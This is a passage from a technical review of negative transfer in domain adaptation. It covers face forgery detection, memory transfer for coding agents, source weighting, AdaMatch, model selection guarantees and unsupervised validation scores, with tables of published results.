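The losses were concentrated where the detectors already worked. On swapped faces, the unadapted detectors averaged 89.3%, and the existing methods lost between 3.5 and 17 points. On wholly synthetic faces, the unadapted average was only 74.0%, and several methods gained. Individual results were erratic. One method lowered the score for one image generator from 93.6% to 43.3%, and another raised the score for a different generator from 57.1% to 100%. *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* argues that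 these methods, built for recognising objects, preserve the content of an image, whereas real and fake faces have the same content and differ only in faint traces. Its own method averaged 92.0% on swapped faces and 83.2% on synthetic ones, but it too fell slightly below the unadapted detectors on some targets.

### Coding agents with memories from other domains

Negative transfer can occur without any training. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from tasks in other domains. An agent first worked through six benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to repairs of large software projects and machine-learning research, and a language model turned the records into memories. For each new task, the agent then received the three most similar memories from the other five benchmarks.

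This design matches Wang and colleagues' definition more closely than most domain adaptation studies do, because it tests the same agent with and without the source. On average, GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of the tasks without memories, 56.0% with general written advice as the memory, and 53.4% with raw records of earlier commands and their output. The raw records lowered the score on two benchmarks, from 31.5% to 27.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 66.7% to 58.3% on MLGym-Bench.

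Both drops are small in absolute terms. The MLGym-Bench scores are all multiples of one twelfth, so that loss appears to be one task out of twelve, and the other is about four tasks out of 89. Better evidence of harm comes from tasks that the agent solved without memories but failed with them. Some memories resembled the new task only on the surface and led the agent to wrong assumptions. Others led it to trust superficial checks of its own work or to apply a familiar routine that the new task did not allow. In one case, the agent applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ project and broke the program.

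The study also includes something like a target-only learner, an agent with 97 memories from the same benchmark. It averaged 60.1% on three of the benchmarks, and an agent with no memories averaged 58.4%. An agent with 431 memories from other domains did better than both, averaging 63.0%, though it had more than four times as many memories as the target-only agent.

### Where nobody has trained a proper target-only learner

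The WILDS, SKADA-Bench, financial text and face forgery studies all lack a target-only learner, so they leave open whether the source was worth having.

The fully labelled ceiling roughly indicates where the missing comparison could change the conclusion. A model trained on a few target labels will rarely beat a similar one trained on all of them, so if the ceiling is barely above the source-only model, target labels can add little. The table reports the highest score among the adaptation methods tested, which slightly overstates the benefit of adaptation because nobody could have known in advance which method would do best.

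| Dataset | Source-only model | Best adapted model | Fully labelled ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (SKADA-Bench) | 70 | 70 | 73 |
| Brain signals (SKADA-Bench, shallow) | 55 | 62 | 64 |
| Amazon reviews (WILDS) | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Camera traps (WILDS) | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| FMoW satellite images (WILDS) | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Office-Home (SKADA-Bench, shallow) | 56 | 58 | 80 |

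For product reviews and brain signals, a model trained only on a few labelled target examples would probably do worse than one trained on the source data. Labelling every brain recording gained only two points over CORAL, which used no target labels.

For satellite images (FMoW), camera traps and Office-Home, the ceiling is 12 to 22 points above the best adapted model. This leaves plenty of room for a target-only learner to do better, but how many labels it would need is unknown. In the WILDS datasets, the ceiling comes from adding the missing labels to the source data, so it is not a target-only figure. Sagawa and colleagues used the true labels of the "unlabelled" satellite images to compute that ceiling. Revealing a few hundred of these labels and training FixMatch or Noisy Student on the target images alone would therefore supply the missing FMoW baseline without new annotation.

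## Can a method use source data without falling below the target-only learner?

A method that ignores its source cannot fall below the target-only learner, but it gains nothing from the source either. Researchers have tried to keep the gains and avoid the losses by changing how much a method relies on each source example or class, or by training several classifiers and using target labels to choose among them.

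### Weighting the source: the discriminator gate

DANN gives every source example the same influence, however misleading its label. Wang and colleagues proposed weighting each example by how common it is in the target relative to the source. They start from an identity. The target risk is an average over target examples, but it also equals a weighted average over source examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(C(F(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\left[\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}\;\ell(C(F(x)),y)\right]$$

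An image-label pair that is twice as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of two, and a pair that never occurs in the target gets a weight of zero. With these weights, the expected loss on the source equals the expected loss on the target only if every pair that occurs in the target can also occur in the source.

Nobody knows these probabilities, but a discriminator can estimate their ratio. Wang and colleagues give it the features of an image together with a label, and train it to output the probability D that the pair comes from the target. Write r for the ratio P_T(x, y)/P_S(x, y). If the discriminator sees both domains equally often, a pair comes from the target r times for every time it comes from the source. The best possible output, and the weight that follows from it, are

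$$D = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{D}{1-D}$$

A discriminator output of 0.5 becomes a weight of 1, 0.2 becomes 0.25, and 0.8 becomes 4. Wang and colleagues call this weighting a discriminator gate.

Ideal weights would completely undo the label damage in the SVHN experiment if photographed and handwritten 3s had alike features. Only 37% of the photographed 3s still have the label 3, while all the MNIST 3s do. For a 3 labelled 3, the target-to-source ratio r is therefore 1/0.37 = 2.7, so the best discriminator outputs 2.7/3.7 = 0.73, which gives a weight of 2.7. For a 3 labelled 8, it outputs 0, which gives a weight of 0. The correctly labelled 37% then have a total weight of 0.37 × 2.7 = 1, so the classifier trains as if every label were right.

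In practice the weights are much rougher, because the discriminator learns about target labels from only a few examples. Wang and colleagues therefore also train it on images without labels, using a dummy value in place of the label. They still align the features, but the discriminator they use for this now takes labels as input too. The classification loss treats the weights as fixed, since the network could otherwise lower its loss by shrinking them.

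The gate improved all six methods on the corrupted SVHN → MNIST task:

| Method | Without the gate | With the gate | Gap with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 81.2% | 83.3% | −8.9 |
| DAN | 78.5% | 82.2% | −8.1 |
| PADA | 69.7% | 81.8% | −5.6 |
| Deep CORAL | 75.2% | 81.0% | −7.0 |
| ADDA | 63.2% | 79.4% | −4.0 |
| DANN | 68.3% | 78.1% | −2.1 |

ADDA gained 16 points and DANN almost 10, and both now do better with the photographs than without them. Wang and colleagues ran the six methods on eight tasks, for a total of 48 cases. The source data hurt in 35 cases without the gate and in four with it, and in those four by at most 0.8 points. All four involve DAN or Deep CORAL, which have no discriminator, so Wang and colleagues added one only to compute the weights.

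The gate also helped when the source was clean. On Office-31 with half of the target labels, clean Amazon pictures had hurt ordinary DANN. Adding the gate raised accuracy from 84.5% to 93.2%, about four points above the version trained without the source.

However, the gate does not make a weak algorithm strong. The best result in the table, 83.3%, is below what AdaMatch and the method of Haeusser and colleagues reached on MNIST with 50 to 100 labels and no photographs. Every gated method here passes the negative transfer gap test, but a developer would probably still do better with a good target-only learner.

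### Which part of the gate does the work?

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, with Amazon pictures as the source and SLR pictures as the target. The table averages over two corruption rates (0.3 and 0.7) and two shares of target labels (10% and 30%).

| Version of DANN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DANN | 61.7% |
| DANN without the source | 65.2% |
| Discriminator sees labels, but no weights | 64.9% |
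| Weights, but no alignment | 67.3% |
| Weights, with alignment of features only | 69.3% |
| Weights, with alignment of features and labels together | 70.6% |
| Complete method | 71.2% |
| Ordinary DANN, with damaged examples removed by hand | 78.7% |

The weights alone raise accuracy by 5.6 points, which is enough to beat the version without source data. Adding alignment brings the total gain to 9.5 points.

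The last row shows that the gate does not always match removing the damaged examples by hand. At a corruption rate of 0.3 with 10% of the target labels, removal by hand gave 85.4%, but the gate gave only 60.7%. That leaves about 25 labelled pictures for 31 classes, which is probably too few for a discriminator to learn which labels go with which pictures. At a corruption rate of 0.7 the two did equally well, perhaps because removal by hand leaves few source pictures to train on.

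### Why protection against conditional shift has a price

Without target labels, the gate changed DANN's accuracy on the two Office-31 tasks by only −0.2 to +1.2 points across four corruption rates. With Amazon as the source, the average gain rose from 0.1 points without target labels to 9.4 with 10% of them and 16.7 with 50%.

No method can guard against conditional shift using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Suppose two post offices receive identical scans, including many of a digit with a long upstroke. Customers at one office use this shape for a 1, and customers at the other use it for a 7. A method that sees only the labelled source photographs and the unlabelled scans must produce the same classifier for both offices, so it misreads the digit at one of them. To avoid this error, a developer needs either target labels or an assumption that rules out one of the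 two offices.

### Matching class by class

Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose an assumption. Their method addresses label shift, where aligning whole domains forces errors. They assume that a feature extractor exists for which each class has the same feature distribution in both domains:

$$P_S(f \mid Y=y) = P_T(f \mid Y=y) \quad\text{for every class } y$$

They call this generalised label shift. A photographed 3 and a scanned 3 may look quite different, but as a group, photographed and scanned 3s must have the same features. The class proportions can differ freely. If the assumption holds, the target features are a mixture of the source classes in new proportions:

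$$P_T(f) = \sum_y w_y\, P_S(f, Y=y), \qquad w_y = \frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}$$

The method therefore weights each source image in DANN's alignment loss by its class's weight w. DANN can then align the domains without matching any scanned 1s to 7s.

The class proportions of the target are unknown, but the classifier's own predictions can reveal them. Suppose that half of the post office's photographs show a 1 and half a 7, and that the classifier reads 90% of the photographed 1s and 80% of the photographed 7s correctly. On the scans it answers "1" 83% of the time. Some of these answers are wrong, and the error rates on the photographs show how many to expect:

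$$0.45\,w_1 + 0.10\,w_7 = 0.83, \qquad 0.05\,w_1 + 0.40\,w_7 = 0.17$$

In the first equation, 0.45 is the share of photographs that are 1s and labeled 1 by the classifier, and 0.10 is the share that are 7s but labeled 1. The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₇ = 0.2, so 90% of the scans are 1s. Counting the scans that the classifier labels 1 would have given 83%.

Solving such equations exactly is unstable when there are many classes and few images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead look for the non-negative weights that come closest to a solution while making the resulting class proportions add up to one. After each pass through the data, they estimate the weights again and average the new estimate with the previous one.

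On MNIST and USPS, with 70% of the images removed for half of the source digits, the estimated weights raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to about 92.5%, compared with 94.5% for the true weights. With the same removal, they raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 60.2% on VisDA and from 51.8% to 57.6% on Office-Home. On the unmodified datasets, the gains were only one to three percentage points. As in the earlier comparison, these figures are each method's best test accuracy during training, and the experiments don't include a target-only learner.

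The method does not protect against conditional shift. Suppose many of the scanned 1s have long upstrokes, and the classifier labels only 60% of all the scanned 1s correctly. It then labels 56% of the scans as 1s. The two equations give w₁ = 1.03 and w₇ = 0.97, so the method treats the classes as almost balanced and aligns the domains much as DANN would. It also cannot prevent swapped classes. If two classes are equally common in both source and target, every weight is 1, even when the features match each source class with the wrong target class.

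### Self-training on both domains: AdaMatch

Berthelot and colleagues built AdaMatch from FixMatch by adding three corrections for the difference between domains. It is designed to make the model's pseudo-labels for target images reliable and has no discriminator.

Most image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales their internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. AdaMatch runs every labelled image through the network twice, once in a batch with target images and once in a batch without them, and computes the loss at a random point between the two outputs. This trains the network to classify the image correctly whether or not target images contribute to the batch statistics.

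AdaMatch adjusts the class proportions of its predictions on target images. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of that class's average prediction on labelled images to its average prediction on target images. If the model predicts two classes in the ratio 30:70 on labelled images and 60:40 on target images, AdaMatch halves the first class's probability for every target image, multiplies the second's by 1.75, and rescales the two to sum to one.

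FixMatch uses a fixed confidence threshold of 0.95, which a model that is unsure even on labelled images would rarely reach on a new domain. AdaMatch instead sets the threshold at 0.9 times the model's average confidence on labelled images, so an average of 0.7 gives a threshold of 0.63.

The table gives AdaMatch's average accuracy by number of target labels per class. The first two rows cover the five datasets of digits, and the other two cover DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches and other pictures in 345 categories.

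| Target labels per class | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no source | – | 68.6% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Digits, with source | 97.8% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| DomainNet, no source | – | 8.2% | 25.7% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet, with source | 28.7% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 46.7% | 52.8% |

On the digits, the source matters only when labels are very scarce, but on DomainNet it still adds 6.4 points with 25 labels per class. AdaMatch did as well with a source and one label per class as it did with no source and ten labels per class, which saves about 3,100 labels over the 345 categories.

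AdaMatch's results on DomainNet are the best evidence that a method can use realistic source images and stay above a strong target-only learner. Without a source, AdaMatch was at least as good as the other four algorithms at every number of labels, so its own baseline is the hardest to beat in the comparison. MCD with a source and 25 labels per class scored 32.5%, 14 points below AdaMatch without a source. But these figures average over 30 pairs of domains, which can hide losses on some of them. The networks also started from random weights, and a pretrained network would probably do better on a few target labels and so need the source less.

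On six DomainNet pairs without target labels, AdaMatch's accuracy was 26.3%. Removing the normalisation step lowered this to 25.2%, removing the adjustable threshold to 23.2%, and removing the correction of class proportions to 17.7%. The correction of class proportions therefore helped most, but it assumes that each class is about as common in the target as in the source. If half of the photographs but 90% of the scans are 1s, the correction pulls a model's scan predictions towards 50:50 even when the model predicts the proportions correctly. A scan that the model gives an 80% probability of being a 1 then gets a 69% probability of being a 7, which passes a threshold of 0.63. A developer who knows the target's true proportions can use them in the formula instead.

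AdaMatch also trains on every source label as if it were correct. Berthelot and colleagues did not test it on a source with conflicting labels, so its good results are evidence that it can handle changes in appearance, but not that it can handle conditional shift.

### Approaching a distant target in steps

Self-training can fail if most of the first pseudo-labels are wrong, which becomes likely when the domains are far apart. A developer who has unlabelled data from intermediate domains can adapt in stages, using the model from each stage to label the data for the next. Li and colleagues' experiment with noisy digits suggests why this might work. Their small network classified most digits correctly at the fourth noise level but only about a quarter at the sixth. Its pseudo-labels would be mostly right at the fourth level, so a network retrained on them would produce more accurate pseudo-labels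 at the sixth.

Tran and colleagues' largest language model did far better on financial news after an intermediate stage of training on film reviews, though their test set had only 93 sentences. Training in stages requires suitable intermediate data, a known order of stages, and labels that keep the same meaning throughout. Mistakes from one stage also carry over to the next.

### Keeping a target-only classifier in reserve

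If the assumption behind one of these remedies is wrong, the developer has no guarantee that the source data won't hurt performance on the target. A developer with some target labels can get that guarantee by training a classifier on each domain and comparing the two on held-out target examples.

Picking the classifier with the higher validation score is not enough, because small samples are noisy. Hanneke and Kpotufe illustrate this in *Help Me Help You* with a single kind of image that belongs to one class only slightly more often than the other. Suppose 55% of these scans are 1s and the rest are 7s, and there are enough photographs to establish that "1" is the better prediction. The post office has 20 labelled scans for training and 20 for validation. There is a 6% chance that 7s are in the majority in both sets, in which case the developer would choose the classifier trained on the scans,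 even though the one trained on the photographs is more accurate.

A more careful rule keeps the source classifier unless the target classifier beats it by more than chance could explain. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, use the margin

$$m = \sqrt{p\,A} + cA, \qquad A = \frac{\log n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is the number of held-out target examples, p the share of them on which the two classifiers disagree, δ the accepted probability of failure and c a constant. The margin is small if the classifiers rarely disagree, because there is then less room for luck.

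Up to constant factors, this rule achieves the better of two error rates, that of learning from the target alone and that of transferring from the source. But a rule can match the target-only rate and still do worse than the target-only learner. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 20% of the scans and the developer accepts a 5% risk of failure. With 100 held-out scans, the first term of the margin alone is 12 points, so the rule would choose a source classifier with 80 correct answers over a target classifier with 90. With 1,000 held-out scans, the first term falls to about 4 points. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the developer has a fair number of labels, and by then target data alone may be enough.

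The rule also chooses one classifier or the other, so it cannot combine what the two datasets show. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure that can:

1. Collect all classifiers that do nearly as well on the labelled target data as the best one.
2. Do the same with the source data.
3. If some classifiers are in both sets, return any of them.
4. If none are, take a narrower version of the target set and return the classifier in it that does best on the source.

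In the photographs where every 3 has a light background and every 8 a dark one, the source set contains accurate rules based on shape and accurate rules based on background. The target set contains rules based on shape, some of them crude, so only the accurate shape rules are in both sets. For the 1s with long upstrokes that American readers labelled 7, the source set contains only "7" and the target set only "1". The sets don't overlap, so the procedure returns "1" from the target set. Pooling the data and fine-tuning both fail in this second case.

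The returned classifier always comes from the target set, which gives the guarantee. Write ε_T for the largest excess error, on the target, of any classifier in the target set, and ε_S for the same quantity on the source. With high probability, the excess error of the result on the target is at most

$$\min\{\varepsilon_T,\;\delta(\varepsilon_S)\}, \qquad \delta(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\mathcal{E}_T(h) : \mathcal{E}_S(h)\le\varepsilon\}$$

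The function δ gives the largest target error a classifier can have if its source error is at most ε. The transfer exponent describes this relation with a power law. The developer does not have to know δ in advance.

The procedure needs enough target labels to rule out bad classifiers. In classification, ε_T is roughly √(d/n), where d measures the flexibility of the classifiers and n is the number of target labels. With d = 10 and 50 labelled scans, ε_T is about 0.45, so the target data would rule out almost no classifiers. The procedure also needs a way to find all the near-best models. This is tractable for linear regression, but nobody has a practical equivalent for neural networks.

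### What no procedure can learn from the data

A developer normally also has to choose the size or type of model, which affects how well the source transfers. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with small neural networks in which source data can help larger networks less, even though they fit the task better. The researchers consider a series of classifier families, each containing the one before, and ask what a developer can achieve without knowing in advance which family transfers best.

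One procedure that uses source data to choose a model has an error rate never worse than that of choosing with target data alone, up to logarithmic factors. It uses the smallest family of classifiers that contains the best source classifier, and relies on the target data if the source is uninformative.

But another family may transfer much better, and no procedure can reliably find it from the data. The proof uses two families, each containing two classifiers that differ only in a small region of inputs, so the learner needs examples from that region to choose between them. Target inputs fall in one family's region far more often than in the other's, and the learner does not know which. Both regions are so rare that, with probability at least 7/8, no training example from either domain falls in them. The learner then has no evidence about which region is more common in the target or which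 classifier is correct there.

Not knowing which family to use can greatly increase the error. Suppose the transfer exponent is 1 for one family and 2 for the other, and the post office has its 60,000 photographs and at most 43 labelled scans. Ignoring constants, someone who knew which family to use could reach an excess error of 1/60,000, while the best guarantee without this knowledge is 1/245. The theorem's constants are loose, so it describes how errors scale with the amount of data but is little help in predicting the error on any single dataset. It still implies a limit on automatic tuning, because a developer can avoid doing much worse than target-only model selection but cannot rule out missing most of the source's value.

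### Fine-tuning from several starting points

A compromise is to consider only a few kinds of shift and let target labels decide between them. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, do this for linear regression. Their method has three steps:

1. Train several models without target labels, each suited to a different kind of shift.
2. Fine-tune each one on the labelled target data, but only in the few directions in which its kind of shift could have changed the right answer.
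3. Keep the model with the lowest error on a separate target validation set.

Fine-tuning needs fewer labels when it is restricted to the directions that the shift affects. If the data have 100 features but the shift affects only five directions, fine-tuning has to estimate about five numbers instead of 100.

Ha and Chen tested this in simulations with 100 features and 200 labelled target examples, half for training and half for validation. They simulated three kinds of shift: a disturbance added to the features, a change in how a few features depend on each other, and a change in how the label influences the features. The table gives the excess squared error on the target for the smallest shift of each kind.

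| | Added disturbance | Changed relations between features | Changed influence of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the source | 53.6 | 1.82 | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning suited to the shift | 0.28 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Model chosen by validation | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Regression on 100 target examples | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 10,000 |
| Regression on 2,000 to 2,500 target examples | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.09 |

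Selecting on the validation set almost always gave the right model. The wrong model can be useless. Under the added disturbance, the version designed for a change in the label's influence had an error of 54.6, no better than regression on the source.

Regression on 100 target examples is too weak a baseline. With as many features as examples, an ordinary regression can fit every label exactly, including the noise, and its predictions on new examples become very inaccurate. A regression that penalises large coefficients would have been a much stronger target-only learner, but Ha and Chen's table does not include one. The last row is more informative because it compares fine-tuning on 100 labels with a regression on 20 to 25 times as many. Fine-tuning came within a factor of two of that regression for two of the three shifts, and within a factor of six for the other.

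The guarantee holds only if at least one of the candidates assumes the right kind of shift. If none does, the method may choose the best of several bad models, because a target-only learner is not among the candidates. A developer can add one with little effect on the error bound, since the validation term grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With two source domains, the method has five candidates, and adding a sixth raises √(log L / n) from 0.127 to 0.134, where L is the number of candidates and n = 100 is the number of validation examples.

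## How can transfer that hurts be detected before and after deployment?

Labelled target examples are the surest way to find out whether a source did harm, but they cost money, and many developers have few or none. Researchers have therefore designed scores that need only unlabelled target data. Developers can use these scores to rank models, but not to prove that a model works on the target.

### Two targets that look the same

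The two post offices whose customers use the same long-upstroke shape for different digits have identical unlabelled scans, so training without target labels produces the same classifier for both. Any score computed from that classifier and those scans is also the same for both, even though the classifier misreads the digit at one of them.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, prove a lower bound on the target error of a classifier h, which complements the upper bound that inspired DANN:

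$$R_T(h) \;\ge\; \max\{\Delta_S,\,\Delta_T\} - R_S(h) - D_1$$

Here Δ_S and Δ_T measure how much the correct labelling rules of the two domains disagree on the extracted features, averaged over the source and target features respectively. D_1 is the distance between the two feature distributions. If the domains are perfectly aligned and the classifier is perfect on the source, but every target label is reversed, Δ_S and Δ_T are 1 and the other two terms are 0, so the target error is 1. Training pushes R_S and D_1 towards zero, which leaves the target error almost equal to the disagreement between the rules, and measuring that disagreement requires target labels.

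Any score computed without target labels needs an assumption about real data. The usual assumption is that images of the same class have similar features across domains. Experiments can show how often this holds, but not whether it holds for a new target.

### PAS: estimating accuracy before adaptation

A developer with several possible sources would like to choose one before spending time on adaptation. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, propose the Potential Adaptability Score for this purpose. It takes four steps:

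1. Pass the source and target images through a pretrained network, and scale every feature vector to length 1.
2. Add up the source vectors of each class and scale the sum to length 1, which gives the class a centre.
3. For each target image, compute the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) to every centre. Call the smallest distance d₁ and the second smallest d₂.
4. Average the relative difference between them over all target images:

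$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T}\frac{d_{2i}-d_{1i}}{d_{2i}}$$

A scan at a distance of 0.30 from the photographed 3s and 0.40 from the photographed 8s contributes 0.25. A scan at distances of 0.38 and 0.40 contributes only 0.05, because it is almost as close to the 8s as to the 3s.

Diniz and colleagues compared PAS with the published accuracies of many adaptation methods on four image benchmarks. The table gives the correlations of PAS, MMD and the A-distance with average target accuracy, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. MMD is the distance that DAN minimises, and the A-distance measures how easily a classifier separates the domains. The signs of both are reversed, so a positive correlation means that smaller distances go with higher accuracy.

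| Score | Office-Home | Office-31 | ImageCLEF | DomainNet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| MMD | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| A-distance | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

PAS is clearly better than the two distances. One reason may be that it is asymmetric, whereas MMD gives the same value for transfer from clip art to photographs as for the reverse. But the correlation of 0.83 overstates how useful PAS is to a developer who wants to rank sources for a single target, because part of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. With clip art from DomainNet as the target and a ResNet-101 network, sketches were the best source, at 56.7% average accuracy, but PAS ranked them last. It ranked photographs first, although they gave only 53.7%.

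The assumption behind the score can fail on ImageCLEF. Many of its pictures contain several objects, so an image can lie close to the centre of a class that is in the picture but is not its label. With ImageNet pictures as the source, PAS was nearly the same for two targets (0.299 and 0.297), but average accuracy was 95.9% on the first and 77.9% on the second.

PAS also does not assign a value to using no source, so it may correctly pick the best of three sources even when transfer from any of them would do worse than training on the target alone.

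### The Transfer Score: ranking adapted models

Once adaptation has started, a developer has to decide which method, settings and stage of training to keep. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, combine three measurements into one number:

$$\mathcal{T} = -\,\mathcal{U} + \mathcal{H} + \frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\ln K}$$

where K is the number of classes.

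- 𝒰 measures how unevenly the classifier divides up the feature space. The classifier has a weight vector for each class, and 𝒰 is the mean squared difference between the angles separating these vectors and the angle they would have if they were evenly spread, arccos(−1/(K−1)). For ten digits that angle is about 96 degrees.
- ℋ, the Hopkins statistic, measures whether the target features form clusters. It compares how far random points lie from the nearest target feature with how far target features lie from each other. It is near 1 for tight clusters and about 0.5 for evenly scattered features.
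- ℳ is the mutual information between the target images and the predictions. It is high when the model is confident about each image and uses all the classes about equally often.

ℳ/ln K reaches its maximum of 1 when a model labels each scan with full confidence and uses each digit for a tenth of the scans. It is 0 when the model labels every scan as the digit 1. However, a model that confidently swaps all the 3s and 8s also scores 1, and neither of the other terms would reveal the swap.

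In a first comparison, the absolute correlation with target accuracy was 0.97 for the Transfer Score, 0.75 for MMD and 0.65 for the A-distance. Yang and colleagues then used the Transfer Score to decide when to stop training. Once it had varied by less than 1% over three epochs (passes through the data), they kept the best-scoring model from those three. This model beat the one from the last epoch in 19 of 21 combinations of method and task. DANN's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 40.2% on transfer from paintings to clip art, and FixMatch's rose from 49.2% to 66.6% on VisDA.

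The score used to select a model can matter as much as the adaptation method. Among models trained with CDAN to adapt from webcam pictures to Amazon pictures, the one with the most confident predictions reached 63.8% accuracy, while the one chosen by the Transfer Score reached 73.3%.

### ACM: catching over-alignment

Target accuracy can decline while alignment continues, as Zhao and colleagues found with DANN on digits. In *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained CDAN on VisDA and found that target accuracy came close to its peak in the first epoch, before the two domains were aligned. In later epochs the features aligned and source accuracy stayed high, but some target images moved to the wrong source class.

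Chen and colleagues noticed that the features of such images are unstable. Early in training, an image and a slightly altered copy of it have similar features, but the two move apart as the image drifts towards the wrong class. Their Augmentation Consistency Metric (ACM) uses this:

$$\text{ACM} = \text{source accuracy} + \tfrac12\left(\text{AC} + \frac{H(\bar q)}{\log K}\right)$$

AC is the share of target images whose predicted class stays the same after the alteration. The last term is the entropy of the average prediction on the target, scaled to be 1 if the model uses all classes equally often and 0 if it uses only one.

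The predictions on target images come from a separate small classifier, trained on the source features after adaptation. This guards against a problem that Chen and colleagues found with mutual information. When they trained networks to maximise it directly, the score kept rising as they gave it more weight, while target accuracy fell sharply. A developer should not judge a model by a score that its training optimised, because that score is no longer evidence of accuracy.

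The table shows how many points of accuracy a developer would have lost on VisDA by choosing a model with each score instead of picking the best one with target labels. The last column pools models from DANN, CDAN, two other adaptation methods and source-only training.

| Score used to choose | DANN | CDAN | All five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-distance | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Entropy (confidence) | 4.8 | 9.3 | 66.3 |
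| SND | 8.5 | 9.8 | 52.1 |
| DEV | 4.4 | 4.7 | 64.3 |
| ACM | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

SND measures how densely target features lie together, and DEV estimates target error by weighting source examples by how much they resemble the target. Both can select a useless model. SND can give a good score to a network that maps all target images to one point, because those features are dense, and DEV becomes unstable when the domains hardly overlap. Pooled over the five methods, ACM lost 1.7 points on Office-Home and 0.3 on DomainNet.

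Because the pool includes source-only models, a developer can in principle use ACM to decide against adaptation. ACM is much less suited to judging a target-only learner, because source accuracy makes up half of the maximum score. A classifier trained only on scans would score lower for misclassifying source photographs, even if it classified every scan correctly.

### A million checkpoints

Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each tested their own score. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) made the largest comparison of such scores, which they call validators, in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They ran ten adaptation algorithms with 100 random settings each on 31 tasks, using two choices of feature layer in part of the experiment, and saved every run at 20 points, which gave a million checkpoints. They ranked the checkpoints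 with each of 35 versions of the validators and compared the rankings with true accuracy, giving the most weight to the checkpoints at the top.

Plain source accuracy was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms, including DANN. On Office-31 and Office-Home, its average rank correlation with target accuracy was 87 on a scale from −100 to 100. SND's correlation was below −70 in every version, so models with higher SND scores usually had lower target accuracy. Source accuracy did poorly on MNIST to MNIST-M and on DomainNet, so a developer facing a large shift may not be able to rely on it.

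The table compares the source-only model with DANN when target labels choose the model and when a validator does.

| Task | Source-only model | DANN, chosen with target labels | DANN, chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.6% | 92.2% | 57.6% |
| Amazon → webcam | 80.4% | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| Webcam → Amazon | 71.5% | 74.2% | 68.4% |
| Clip art → art (Office-Home) | 60.2% | 63.0% | 56.7% |
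| Photographs → clip art (DomainNet) | 56.9% | 62.2% | 56.9% |

When target labels were used to select the DANN model, it beat the source-only model on all 31 tasks. When source accuracy was used instead, DANN was better on six tasks, worse on five and within a tenth of a point on the other 20. The ties probably arise because every run started from the source-only model, and selecting by source accuracy favoured checkpoints that had hardly changed. On those 20 tasks, a developer would avoid harm but use a lot of computing for almost no gain.

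Adaptation without target labels can still help. MCC, a method that penalises predictions split between classes instead of aligning the domains, beat the source-only model on 30 of the 31 tasks even when a validator chose the model. The exception was MNIST to MNIST-M, the only task that did not use a network pretrained on ImageNet, where MCC scored 49.9% and the source-only model 57.6%.

Lalou and colleagues found a similar spread in SKADA-Bench. The correlation between a validator's score and target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for source accuracy weighted towards target-like examples, and at most 0.06 for SND, DEV and entropy. When either of the two best validators gave a score near 1, true accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

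Circular validation adapts a model from source to target, uses it to label the target data, adapts back to the source using those labels, and checks the resulting predictions against the true source labels. It can miss swapped classes. If the first model labels every scanned 3 as an 8 and every scanned 8 as a 3, adapting back can undo the swap and produce a perfect score.

### What tuning on target labels does to published results

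Most published accuracies are not what a developer without target labels would get. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) compared adaptation papers with their official code. Most of the code selected models by accuracy on labelled target data, whatever method the paper described. With this selection, the newest algorithms appeared to beat DANN by more than 20 points, but few papers had re-run DANN with an equally careful search.

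The practice raises published accuracy, by 35 points for DANN on MNIST to MNIST-M. It also favours methods with many settings, because they have more chances of a lucky result. This may explain why Lalou and colleagues found that some methods, including KMM and two based on optimal transport, lost up to 10% of accuracy under realistic selection.

It also doesn't account for the labels used for tuning, which could have trained a target-only learner instead. Imani and colleagues, for example, used 100 labelled images per task for tuning.

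### What a labelled check costs

A labelled test set settles the question that the scores leave open, and statistics gives its size. In the corrupted SVHN → MNIST test, DANN reached 76.0% without the source and 68.3% with it. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% level, and gives each model its own random test set. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, each set needs

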